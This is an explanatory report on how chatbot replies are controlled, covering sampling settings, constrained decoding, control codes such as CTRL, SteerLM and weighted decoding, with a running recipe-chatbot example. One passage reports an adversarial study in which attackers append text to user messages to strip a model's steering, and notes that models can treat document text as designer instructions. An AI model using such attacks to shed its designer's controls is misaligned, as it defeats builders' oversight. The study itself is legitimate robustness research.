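# Control codes and constrained decoding in chatbots: what they guarantee and where they fall short

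## How a chatbot writes a reply, and what can be guaranteed about it

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Nearly all current chatbots run on a large language model, a system that has learned from a huge body of text which words tend to follow which. Its developers have trained it further to answer questions and follow instructions. People who build a product on such a model usually want its replies to be sensible, but also to have a certain length, a certain tone and a layout that other software can read. This report uses the word "attributes" for properties of a reply that someone wants to control, such as length, tone and layout.

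Most techniques for controlling the attributes of a chatbot's reply make an attribute more likely, but a few guarantee it. Whether a builder gets a guarantee depends less on how firmly they word the requirement than on where in the writing process the control acts. For example, a builder might want to control a chatbot that talks a beginner through a recipe, message by message, and can also order missing ingredients from a grocery shop.

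### From tokens to sentences

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* estimates that a token averages about 3.5 characters and that 100 tokens are roughly 60 to 80 words.

Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 60 words takes some 75 to 100 rounds of this. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities at each step:

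$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x$ is a text of $n$ tokens, $x_i$ is the token in position $i$, and $x_{<i}$ is all the tokens before it. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) start from this formula in *CTRL*, an early language model built to be controllable. The formula is the chain rule of probability and holds exactly, but the model learns an estimate of each factor in training.

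The step from scores to probabilities also has a formula. If token $i$ has score $s_i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a positive number that the builder or the model's provider sets. Suppose the recipe chatbot has written "Heat the oil in a" and only five tokens are in the running. (A real vocabulary is far larger; CTRL's had about 250,000 tokens.) The starting probabilities below are invented, but the rest follows from the formula.

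| Next token | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | T = 1, "sauté" forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frying | 40% | 58% | 30% | 42% |
| large | 25% | 23% | 24% | 26% |
| pan | 20% | 15% | 21% | 21% |
| skillet | 10% | 4% | 15% | 11% |
| sauté | 5% | 1% | 11% | 0% |

At temperature 1, one in twenty replies that reach this point continues with "sauté", a word the beginner may not know. Lowering the temperature makes the most probable token more likely, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. Two other common settings exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold.

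For some questions, the software should always take the most probable token instead of drawing at random. Keskar and colleagues give the example of asking for the capital of Australia. A well-trained model puts most of its probability on Canberra and some on Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Darwin and Perth, so a random draw will sometimes produce a wrong answer. But always taking the top token made the models of that time repeat phrases and sentences. As a compromise, Keskar and colleagues proposed nearly always taking the top token while lowering the scores of tokens already in the text.

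Builders today often cannot change these settings. According to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, temperature, top-k and the nucleus threshold have no effect on Claude 5 Sonnet. A user who tabulated the settings of OpenAI's models in a forum thread, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, found that the reasoning models generally allow no sampling settings either. Reasoning models also write working text before the answer. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, any response from that model can begin with such "thinking" blocks, whose text is hidden from the user by default. A 60-word limit on the recipe chatbot's messages therefore applies only to the visible text, and a count of all the tokens the model writes will overstate a message's length.

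### What the prompt carries

In the formula, $x_{<i}$ consists of the prompt followed by the reply so far. The prompt is the text that the software gives the model before the reply begins. The recipe chatbot's prompt contains the designer's instructions ("You help beginners cook. Give one step at a time"), perhaps a few sample exchanges, the recipe, and every turn of the conversation so far, where a turn is one message by one party. In the simplest arrangement, the model keeps no memory between turns, so the twentieth reply can take account of a nut allergy mentioned in the user's first message only if the software sends that message again.

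*AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected 707 instructions for 50 practical applications. They averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 separate requirements, and the longest was 15,630 words. The model receives such instructions as tokens, like everything else in the prompt. Their only effect is to shift the probabilities of the next token, often by a lot.

### Where control can enter

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, a survey of the research, write controlled generation as a small change to the formula:

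$$p(x \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, C)$$

where $C$ is the condition the text should meet, such as a topic or a tone. The builder can bring $C$ in at three places.

Training changes the model, and so the probabilities it computes for any given text. A developer can train the model on text that carries control codes, labels naming the kind of text wanted, or can fine-tune an existing model on a smaller set of good examples. The prompt leaves the model alone and changes what stands in $x_{<i}$. Decoding, the procedure that turns probabilities into text, comes after the model has done its computation: the software can raise or lower the scores of some tokens before it picks one, or forbid them outright. (Liang and colleagues also list methods that alter the model's internal activity as it runs. Those need access to the inside of the model, which customers of a hosted model do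 not have.)

Most builders control the model through its prompt. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the makers of 86 systems in live or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. The systems were agents, programs in which a language model carries out a multi-step task, and more than nine in ten served people directly. In 70% of cases, the builders prompted a ready-made model without training it further. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 17 used closed models, which they could reach only through the provider's interface. Such teams can control decoding only in the ways the provider allows.

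Instructions and training can't guarantee that a word never appears, but decoding can. As the last column of the table of tokens shows, the formula for $p_i$ never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, because the exponential of any score is greater than zero. An instruction or a round of training can lower the probability of "sauté" to one in a thousand, but the word can still appear. If an unwanted word has that probability at each step, a reply of 80 tokens contains at least one such word about 8% of the time. Top-k and nucleus sampling discard only the tokens that score low at the current step, and "sauté" will score high in another sentence. To exclude the word everywhere, the software has to set its probability to zero at every step, whatever the model's scores.

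### Three grades of assurance

The highest grade of guarantee is a hard constraint, a rule that every completed output satisfies because of how the software produces it. The best-known example is a schema, a formal description of the fields and value types that a structured output must have. In *Structured outputs*, Anthropic promises responses that comply with the customer's schema through constrained decoding, which gives zero probability to every token that would break the schema. Anthropic introduced the feature in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026, according to its announcement, *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025).

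That definition covers only completed replies. An anonymous technical page, *Structured generation hidden complexity thresholds*, says that Anthropic's guarantee lapses when the model refuses the request or reaches the token limit. In the second case, the software receives an incomplete form. A hard constraint also enforces only the rule as written, so a valid order form can still contain a mistaken order for 40 kilograms of salt.

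Any control short of a hard constraint is soft control, which makes an attribute more likely without ensuring it. Soft control has two grades. A rule is true at a measured rate if someone has run the chatbot on a known set of inputs and counted how often the rule held, and merely encouraged if nobody has. The same sentence in the same prompt can have either grade, depending on whether anyone has tested it. A measured rate also applies only to the model and inputs it was measured on. Pan and colleagues report that moving to a newer model can break a working system, and that some teams therefore keep the old model running alongside the new one.

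Qi and colleagues computed two rates, the share of individual requirements a model met and the share of instructions for which it met every requirement. OpenAI's o1-mini, the best model on the first measure, met 59.8% of requirements but fully met only 26.9% of instructions. No model tested exceeded 27.2% on the second measure. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but a gap between the two rates will remain, partly because missing one requirement is enough to fail a whole instruction. If a chatbot keeps each of eight rules 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it keeps all eight in only 66% of replies. In practice, failures cluster. If they were independent, o1-mini, at 59.8% on each of about twelve requirements, would have fully met well under 1% of instructions. A claim that a model "follows instructions 95% of the time" could refer to either rate, so a builder should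 ask which one it means.

Liang and colleagues use "hard" and "soft" differently. They call control over structure and vocabulary "hard control" and control over sentiment, style and topic "soft control", whatever the method. A word limit enforced only by a request in the prompt is therefore hard control in their usage but soft under the grades above.

### Eight requirements for the recipe chatbot

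Before choosing a method, the designer can list the requirements and work out how to tell when each one has failed. Suppose a cooking chatbot has eight. When the user runs out of something, the chatbot fills in a valid order form, with an item, a quantity and a unit that the shop's software can read. No reply contains a word from a banned list, such as "obviously" or "simply", which make a slow learner feel slower. Each reply is under 60 words and gives one step. About half of the replies contain a question, so that the user keeps reporting back. The vocabulary suits a beginner, the tone is warm, and none of the cooking advice is unsafe.

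| Requirement | What can check it | Best grade within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Valid order form | A program | True of every completed output |
| No banned word | A program | True of every completed output |
| Under 60 words | A program | True of every reply the user sees, if the software can reject replies |
| One step per message | A classifier; a program can check only the layout | Measured rate |
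| A question in about half the turns | A program, over many turns | Measured rate |
| Beginner's vocabulary | A classifier; a program for a fixed word list | Measured rate |
| Warm tone | A classifier, roughly | Measured rate |
| No unsafe cooking advice | A person who knows food safety | Merely encouraged, until such a person has reviewed many replies |

Models given rules only in the prompt still break some of them, even rules that a program can check. The standard test of this is IFEval, which *When Thinking Fails* (2025) describes as 541 prompts with 25 types of program-checkable rules, such as word counts, formats and required keywords. Qi and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 87.0% on IFEval and 58.5% on their own longer instructions. Checking by program makes it easy to measure how often a model follows the rules, but guaranteeing that it follows them requires another mechanism.

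Constrained decoding is the mechanism for the order form and the banned words. A ban on "obviously" must also cover the capitalized "Obviously" and every sequence of smaller tokens that spells the word. It does not block phrases with a similar meaning, such as "as anyone can see".

Length is harder to guarantee. A cap on tokens is a poor way to keep a reply under 60 words, because 60 words may take 75 tokens or 100, and the cap can cut the reply off mid-sentence, possibly halfway through "turn off the gas". *PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual alternative, in which a program checks the finished output and, if it fails, asks the model for another. If nine replies in ten pass and the attempts are independent, three attempts in a row will all fail one time in a thousand. If the program sends a short stock message in that case, every message the user sees is under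 60 words. The drawbacks are delay and an occasional dull reply.

To check the rule "one step per message", a program can confirm that a message has only one numbered item, but that item may contain several steps, as in "Chop the onion, fry it, and meanwhile boil the pasta." Qi and colleagues handle such mixed requirements by having a language model find the relevant part of the reply and a program do the counting. If an abstract must have at least 100 words, the model picks out the abstract and the program counts its words. For the recipe, the model would list the separate actions and the program would count them, so the result would be only as reliable as the model's list.

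The question requirement is also odd because no single reply can break it. It applies to a whole conversation, or better, a few hundred. A program can count the question marks across them, but the designer has to decide whether "Smells good, right?" counts as a question.

Checking vocabulary and tone requires an attribute classifier, a model that estimates whether a text has a given attribute. A word list catches "julienne" and "deglaze" but misses "cook until it coats the back of a spoon", which uses only easy words but doesn't tell a beginner what to look for. Requests from real users are mostly hard to check by rule in this way. *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) collected such requests, found an average of 3.5 requirements in each, judged checking by fixed rules infeasible, and used a language model as the judge. Classifiers and model judges also make errors, so a compliance rate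 measured with one is only the share of replies that it judged compliant. Narrowing the requirement before measuring it helps. Vir and colleagues give "no more than five highlights" as a good criterion because it is easy to measure, and a demand that highlights be "specific and not overly broad or generic" as a bad one because it is vague. "Warm" is closer to the bad example, but it could be narrowed to "acknowledges what the user has just done before giving the next step", which two raters could agree on.

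Unsafe advice is the hardest of the eight, because whether a reply is safe often depends on things outside the text. "Let the rice cool" is fine unless the user then leaves it on the counter overnight. A strong language model can flag many bad replies, but a person has to set the standard and decide the doubtful cases. A review can also miss unsafe advice because it is rare. If a chatbot gives unsafe advice in 1 of every 100 replies on average, a review of 300 replies will find none about one time in twenty.

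### What practitioners ask for

*We Need Structured Output* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on which output constraints builders want. It reports a survey of 51 users of an in-house tool for writing and testing prompts at a large technology company, conducted over two weeks in the fall of 2023. Of the respondents, 58.8% were software engineers, and the rest were consultants, analysts, researchers, designers and others. Extensive experience with prompts was reported by 62.7%. Each respondent could describe up to three real situations in which a constraint on the output would be necessary or useful, which yielded 134 use cases.

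Most of them concern form. A standard or custom format, such as a bulleted list, accounts for 26.1% of use cases, a choice from a fixed list of options for 23.9%, and valid JSON (a common text format for data in named fields) and length for 16.4% each. The largest groups concerned with meaning are leaving out certain terms or content and staying truthful, at 8.2% each, followed by style, tone or persona at 6.7%. The shares add up to more than 100% because some cases fall into more than one group. About seven in ten of the labels that Liu and colleagues assigned are for form.

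The division between form and meaning does not quite match the division between what software can and cannot guarantee. The survey classifies a ban on particular words as a constraint on meaning, yet decoding can enforce it. For most groups of constraints, the majority of respondents wanted exact compliance, including on truthfulness, which no decoding rule can guarantee. They accepted approximate compliance on style and length, although length is the easiest thing on the list to count. Demand for a guarantee therefore doesn't show that one is available, and marking "no unsafe advice" as essential doesn't make it more enforceable.

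Some respondents found that showing the model a few examples of the desired fields worked "fairly well", but they still wanted a formal guarantee of the output's form, because other software reads the output and fails when an answer is malformed. They described writing extra code to repair malformed answers and requesting several answers to find a valid one, and estimated that a guarantee could save up to "dozens of hours of work per week". They preferred to set objective, countable rules with buttons and menus, and to use plain language for requirements like "respond in a cheerful manner".

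The survey's results are skewed toward form, though. All the respondents worked for one company, most were engineers, and the survey asked about "constraints", a word that suggests file formats more than tone. Liu and colleagues caution that casual users of chatbots may want other things. Cooking teachers, for example, would presumably have ranked tone and safety much higher. The survey also predates Anthropic's schema guarantee by two years, so part of what the respondents wanted is now available.

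Later work has adopted the survey's categories with little retesting. Vir and colleagues applied them to 2,087 prompts that developers had shared publicly and derived 12,623 criteria for checking outputs, about six per prompt. General-purpose chatbots were the largest domain. GPT-4o wrote the criteria, and its instructions included the survey's categories. The collection therefore shows that the categories fit a wide range of prompts, but it is weak evidence of how much developers care about each one. *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of instruction following, observes that real requests mix format rules with instructions about meaning, and it spreads both over several turns of a conversation.

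Pan and colleagues are a better guide to what happens after builders state their requirements. Their respondents named reliability, meaning consistently correct behavior over time, as the top difficulty in development. Of the teams studied, 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate outputs, and 75% ran no formal benchmark, relying instead on expert feedback or on comparing two versions with live users. Some of these teams surely count failures carefully, but it seems likely that many requirements in working products are merely encouraged, and that nobody has measured how often they are met.

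## Training a model to obey control codes

Besides prompting, developers who can train a model themselves can attach a label, called a control code, to each piece of training text. The model learns how text with one label differs from text with another, and developers then pick the label they want when the model is in use. This method is called conditional training. Few chatbots now offer fixed codes, but the instructions that replaced them work on the same principle and share many of its weaknesses.

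### The procedure

Suppose the makers of the recipe chatbot have 50,000 replies written by cooking teachers, half from classes for beginners and half from classes for experienced cooks. They put the label "beginner" or "experienced" in front of each reply and train the model to predict the text that follows. Once the chatbot is running, its software adds the label "beginner" before the model writes each reply.

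The model learns $p(x \mid c)$, the earlier formula for controlled generation with a code $c$ as the condition. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its scores, to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{i} \log p_\theta(x_i^k \mid x_{<i}^k, c^k)$$

Here $k$ is the index of the training text and $\theta$ is the model's parameters. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the next token in the text, so training raises the probability of the tokens that tend to follow a given label. The formula doesn't define "beginner", so for a model trained from scratch, the label means whatever the texts carrying it have in common.

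Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, use a second formula to show what the label adds. Without one, the model has to guess from the words so far which code $c$ would fit, and its prediction is an average over the possible codes, weighted by that guess:

$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x_{<i})\, p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

Suppose that 1% of the beginners' texts and 9% of the others continue "Heat the oil in a" with "sauté", and that the words so far fit both kinds equally well. The unlabeled model gives "sauté" a probability of 5%, as in the earlier table of tokens, but with the code "beginner" the probability is 1%. The code also matters when the user writes like a chef. An unlabeled model would then shift toward the experienced cooks' vocabulary, because it infers the kind of text from the context, no matter who wrote it. Ideally, a code makes that inference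 unnecessary.

### CTRL

Conditioning on attributes is an older idea, but Keskar and colleagues scaled it up in 2019 with CTRL. The model had 1.63 billion parameters, which was large for its time, and trained on 140 GB of text for about two weeks on 256 processor cores.

The codes came from the text's sources, so nobody labeled it by hand. They included "Wikipedia", "Books" for the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg, "Reviews" for Amazon product reviews, and a code for most of the 45 subreddits (discussion boards on the website Reddit), such as "Legal" for r/legaladvice. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* reports over 50 codes in total. The training software cut the data into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the source's code at the front of every one. Some codes took a second code after them: "Reviews" could be followed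 by a rating from 1.0 to 5.0, and "Links" was followed by the web address of the page.

CTRL continued the same opening differently depending on the control code. Given "A knife" and the code "Reviews", it generated a review saying that a knife is a tool and this one does the job well, with a rating of 4.0. With the code "Horror", it generated a scene in which a knife handle came through a hole and somebody screamed. It continued "My neighbor is" with a complaint about a jerk under "Relationships" and with a threatened lawsuit over a swimming pool under "Legal".

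Web addresses, even invented ones, gave finer control. Keskar and colleagues made up a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister and changed only the year. CTRL wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. But the 2007 address was dated September, and Gordon Brown had replaced Blair that June. The model had learned which names tend to appear near "2007" rather than exactly who was in office.

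These selected samples show that a code can change a text a great deal, but Keskar and colleagues did not count how often the change was the intended one. In the terms of the previous section, such a control is merely encouraged.

The model also works in reverse. By Bayes' rule,

$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\, p(c)$$

so anyone with the model can compute the probability of a given text under each code and rank the sources it most resembles. Keskar and colleagues gave every code the same prior probability $p(c)$, because the true shares of the training data favored the largest sources too heavily. "Carbs are your enemy when you want to get lean" came out closest to three subreddits on fitness, weight loss and the low-carbohydrate keto diet. For the recipe chatbot, a draft reply that is four times as probable under "beginner" as under "experienced" would get an 80% probability of being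 beginner's text, so the trained model doubles as an attribute classifier. It is a delicate one. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." took r/conspiracy off the list of closest sources and put a subreddit of simple explanations at the top. The ranking also has no bearing on whether a statement is true.

### Choosing the labels

Labels can come from metadata that already accompanies a text, such as its web address or star rating, or from a classifier that reads the text. Metadata takes almost no extra work to use, but it covers only what somebody recorded, which doesn't include warmth. A classifier can label any attribute it can recognize, but running it takes computation. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, had a language model write a short topic for every training document. This took about 1,500 hours of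 processor time, roughly as much as training their 1.6-billion-parameter model. Labeling 50,000 cooking replies would take very little computation, and the classifier's mistakes would matter more. If it mistakes exclamation marks for warmth, the model will learn to produce exclamation marks when given the "warm" code.

Many attributes are continuous, while codes are discrete, so the developer has to divide the scale into buckets, as the Amazon ratings already do. A few wide buckets give the model many examples of each code, and many narrow ones allow finer control. The recipe chatbot's makers might settle on these:

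| Attribute | Source of the label | Codes | What a code might bring along |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | A program | under 20; 20–39; 40–59; 60 or more | Short replies that leave out warnings |
| Contains a question | A program | yes; no | Small talk |
| Vocabulary | The class the reply came from | beginner; experienced | Only easy dishes |
| Tone | A classifier | cool; neutral; warm | Praise, even for mistakes |

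Control codes suit the requirement that about half the turns contain a question. Before each reply, the software can choose at random, with equal odds, whether to set the code for a question, which is simpler than relying on the model to track the proportion.

Developers usually leave the label out of some training examples, because a model trained only with labels does badly without them. Gao and colleagues measured this using web addresses as labels and ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. A model trained normally averaged 55.7, while one trained only on labeled text averaged 50.3 when tested without labels. Mixing in 10% unlabeled text raised the score to 56.4, and saving that 10% for the end of training raised it to 56.7. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, preferred to spread the unlabeled 10% throughout training, so that every intermediate version of the model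 works without labels.

That remedy can fail when the prompt is short. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained small models on an artificial language with 32 possible grammars, using labels that named the rules that applied. They left the labels out of half the training examples. They then tested whether each model could grammatically complete a sequence given only its start, without a label.

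| Start of the sequence | No labels in training | Labels for 3 of 5 levels of rules | Labels for all 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 81% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 tokens | 83% | 88% | 74% |
| 25 tokens | 82% | 88% | 83% |

The models trained with detailed labels could not work out the grammar from five tokens, although the model trained without labels could. Higuchi and colleagues confirmed this by trying to recover the grammar from those models' internal activity, and at five tokens they did no better than chance. Real language is far messier, so the size of the effect will not carry over. But the first message to a chatbot is often as short as "dinner?", so a developer who has trained a model with codes would be wise to send one every time.

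### Why a code guarantees nothing

Like any soft control, a code doesn't rule out unwanted words. In the example, "sauté" still has a 1% probability after the code "beginner".

A control code brings in whatever its training texts had in common, not just what its name suggests. CTRL's code "Diet" stands for r/keto, so a recipe chatbot using it would presumably offer few recipes with rice. The sample that Keskar and colleagues print for "Reviews" with a rating of 5.0 is enthusiastic, but specifically about a hair product. Fan and colleagues labeled text by topic and format, then amplified the label's effect during decoding. Under the topic "Fashion & Beauty", the control worked in the sense that their model wrote about fashion, even when explaining why Julius Caesar was assassinated. The reason it gave was "his taste in makeup", and with more amplification, that he wore too much jewelry.

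Rare labels are a second problem. In the data that Gao and colleagues used, 2% of the web addresses accounted for 65% of the text, and each of the rest had about a hundred documents or fewer. A model can't learn much about a style from so few documents, and users can't tell from its output that a code was rare.

Combinations of codes get rare even faster. The recipe chatbot's codes allow 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 combinations, which would get about 1,000 replies each if the replies were spread evenly, but they won't be. If the teachers of experienced cooks were mostly brisk, the data may hold only a handful of replies that are short, warm and technical, and the model has to extrapolate from the others. This sometimes works. CTRL combined "Diet" with a translation format and wrote coherent English and German lines about losing weight. It also continued a French prompt under "Politics", although Keskar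 and colleagues found no such combination in the training data. Again, these are single samples. *MOSAIC* (2026), which trains a few control tokens for each category of unsafe content and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, still lists interference between categories and the exponential number of combinations among its main difficulties.

### Codes for good and bad text

CTRL's codes describe where a text came from. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used codes to mark whether a text was wanted. They used a program to score every sentence of the training data, then put a "good" marker in front of sentences above a threshold and a "bad" marker in front of the others. Keeping the bad sentences was less simple than deleting them, but it let the model learn from them. They also found that labeling each sentence worked much better than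 labeling whole documents.

They tested this on offensive language, personal information and badly formatted computer code, with models of 124 million parameters. The output's average offensiveness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell about thirteenfold, from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with the "good" marker. Using the markers from the start also worked better than training normally and adding them in a later round. However, the same classifier labeled the training data and scored the results, so any kind of offensive sentence it fails to detect would have been missed both times.

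Because the markers stand between sentences, the model also learns to write them, so it could write "bad" in the middle of a reply and continue with text to match. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which covers the same experiments, explains that the software prevents this by setting the probability of that marker to zero. This hard constraint on a single token protects the soft control that the markers provide over the rest of the reply.

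Around the same time, some researchers were testing control codes on chatbots in live conversation, and SteerLM (2023) used scored attributes to train large chatbots. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes a version in which a 13-billion-parameter model learns to predict nine attributes of a reply on a scale from 0 to 4. That model labels a collection of conversations, and a 70-billion-parameter model then trains on the replies and their scores. SteerLM's original attributes included quality, humor and helpfulness, according to *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024). A designer can therefore ask for high helpfulness and little humor, and change the scores later without retraining.

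But asking for a 4 does not ensure a reply that deserves one. *HelpSteer2* (2024) points out that nothing in the original method checks whether the replies match the requested scores. Its revision, SteerLM 2.0, has the model write several replies and trains it toward the distribution that Bayes' rule prescribes,

$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply and $a$ the requested scores. The first factor on the right comes from a model that rates replies. The match is still approximate. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* also found, in its own reimplementation of the original SteerLM, that the trained model had moved far from its starting point and wrote text with very high perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds improbable.

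### Metadata in pretraining since 2025

Interest in codes has revived since 2025, though mostly because labels may help a model learn faster. Gao and colleagues put the site's address in front of each training document and removed the addresses for the last 10% of training. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched one trained normally on 50% more text.

The model also responded to labels when it was used. Adding an invented web address to suit each test, such as factquizmaster.com, raised its average score from 56.7 to 57.2, while the ordinary model's rose by 0.1. The choice of address mattered more when the prompt contained no worked examples. On a common-sense test, the model scored 60.9 with a trivia site's address and 53.6 with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts.

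Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the gain from this training schedule, possibly because they used different data and tests. With their own method, web addresses did speed up training, and a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched ordinary training on 100 billion. The gain appeared only when the test prompt included five worked examples, which fits what Higuchi and colleagues found about short prompts. Labels for quality, topic and format did not speed up training. Adding a quality label to the web address lowered the average score from 47.8 to 46.1, below the 46.7 of ordinary training.

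A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), traced part of this to the earlier quality labels having only three levels. Quality scores given to one decimal place sped up training about as much as web addresses did, and free-form topic labels also helped, though less. Using the address and the finer quality score together still brought no lasting benefit.

Topic and format labels, which were useless for speed in the first study, were the most effective for steering output, but only when amplified. Simply adding "Topic: Health, Format: Knowledge Article" to the input raised GPT-4o's average rating of the continuations from 8.01 to 8.26 out of 10, and the equivalent label for history barely changed the ratings (5.35 and 5.23). Amplifying the labels raised the ratings to 9.07 for health and 7.15 for history. The ratings are a rough measure of control because they cover coherence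 and correctness as well as relevance, but they suggest that a code can have quite a weak effect without amplification.

The practice has reached large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that each of that model's training examples began with a readable line giving the type of content, language, domain and source. The labels' stated purpose is efficient learning, and a builder shouldn't assume that such a model will obey them in a chat after several further rounds of training. *MAPLE* (2026) tests questions whose answers depend on the country, and separately varies whether the model had labels in training and whether it gets them at use. The same design would show whether any given model obeys its labels.

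### Instructions as labels

Gao and colleagues also replaced each web address with a random string and got the same benefit in training, so a label doesn't need meaning to group documents. An invented random string would have been useless for steering, but an invented address worked, presumably because the model could use the words in it.

Instruction tuning takes this much further. The developer trains an existing model on pairs of an instruction and a suitable response, and the loss is the same as before, except that $c$ is now free text: "Explain one step, warmly, to someone who has never cooked." The model already knows most of these words from its earlier training, so it can often follow an instruction that none of the examples contained. (Developers usually add further training on ratings of replies, which is a separate procedure.)

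Instruction-tuned models are easier to adapt than models trained on control codes. *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021) objected that conditional training takes great effort and leaves a model "restricted to the codes in the dataset". If the recipe chatbot's designer later decides that replies should mention washing hands, a model trained on codes needs new labels and another round of training. With an instruction-tuned model, the designer adds a sentence to the prompt, which also works on a hosted model that somebody else trained.

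Replacing control codes with written instructions lost some useful properties. The makers of a coded model can look up which texts were labeled "warm", but nobody can list the texts that gave the instruction "be warm" its effect. A team can test all 48 combinations of codes but not every possible wording of an instruction, and two wordings that mean the same to a person may have different effects. Instructions also share one channel with everything else in the prompt, which Castillo and colleagues blame for models' tendency to treat a user's text, or a document, as if it were an instruction from the designer.

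They also came closest to comparing fixed codes with written instructions directly. Starting from the same 2.8-billion-parameter model, they trained one version to follow written instructions and another to follow a SteerLM-style list of attributes with levels. Each version had to express a given concept in its replies, and attackers then added text to the user's message to remove that concept. Without an attack, the written instructions had the stronger effect. Under attack, the result depended on the attacker. Instructions kept 85% of their effect and the attribute list 73% against a language model that proposed and refined the added text, but 69% and 82% against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. So fixed codes are not clearly more robust than instructions when both are given in the prompt.

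Giving the codes a separate channel did help. Castillo and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model from scratch with 844 codes, which enter through a component that influences the writing but that the text cannot alter. Against the first attacker, the codes kept 92% of their effect, while an ordinary prompt to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a ready-made chat model of similar size, kept 26%. Users don't have to know the codes, since a small additional model translates a one-sentence description into them, though this makes the control slightly less robust. The control remains soft, and an attacker who can alter the model's internal activity removes much of it. The model is also weaker in general, scoring 35% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 57% for the Qwen model, which was trained on more than twenty times as much text.

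## Steering word choice while the model writes

Developers have to choose control codes before training, but they can use weighted decoding on a finished model. This method raises or lowers token scores as the model writes. Researchers built several such systems between 2019 and 2021. Most chatbots now use written instructions instead, but researchers are actively studying a related method that changes the model's internal activations.

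### Adding weights to the scores

The software gives each candidate token $w$ a new score:

$$\text{score}(w) = \log p(w \mid x_{<i}) + \sum_k \lambda_k f_k(w, x_{<i})$$

A feature $f_k$ is a number that describes the token in its context, for instance 1 if the token is on a list of kitchen jargon and 0 if it isn't. The builder sets the weight $\lambda_k$. Adding $\lambda$ to a token's score multiplies its probability by $e^{\lambda}$, and the software then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 100%. In the earlier table of tokens, "sauté" had a probability of 5% after "Heat the oil in a". A weight of −3 on jargon cuts that to 0.26%, or about 1 in 380. Constrained decoding is the case where the penalty is infinite, which is the only way to bring the probability to zero.

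A word list can't capture an attribute like warmth, which takes a classifier. Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a classifier with the model:

$$p(w \mid x_{<i}, a) \propto p(w \mid x_{<i})\, p(a \mid x_{<i}, w)$$

Here $a$ is the attribute. The first factor on the right is the model's own probability for the token, and the second is the probability that the reply will have the attribute if it continues with that token. This is weighted decoding with a single feature, $\log p(a \mid x_{<i}, w)$, and a weight of 1.

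Suppose the recipe chatbot has written "Now" and is about to tell the user what to do with a sauce. The model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A classifier estimates the probability that each will lead to a message a beginner understands as 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. Multiplying the two probabilities for each token gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.18. Dividing these products by their total, 0.46, gives new probabilities of about 0.22, 0.39 and 0.39.

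| Next token | Model's probability | Classifier's estimate | Combined | Combined, weight 3 | Combined, weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reduce | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| simmer | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| boil | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.97 |

The last two columns use larger weights, which raise the classifier's estimate to the third or tenth power. At a weight of 10, the classifier almost entirely determines the choice of word.

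### Four ways to estimate the attribute

The second factor is hard to compute. An ordinary classifier would have to run once for every candidate token, and vocabularies often have 20,000 tokens or more. It would also have to classify unfinished replies. Four well-known systems handle these problems differently.

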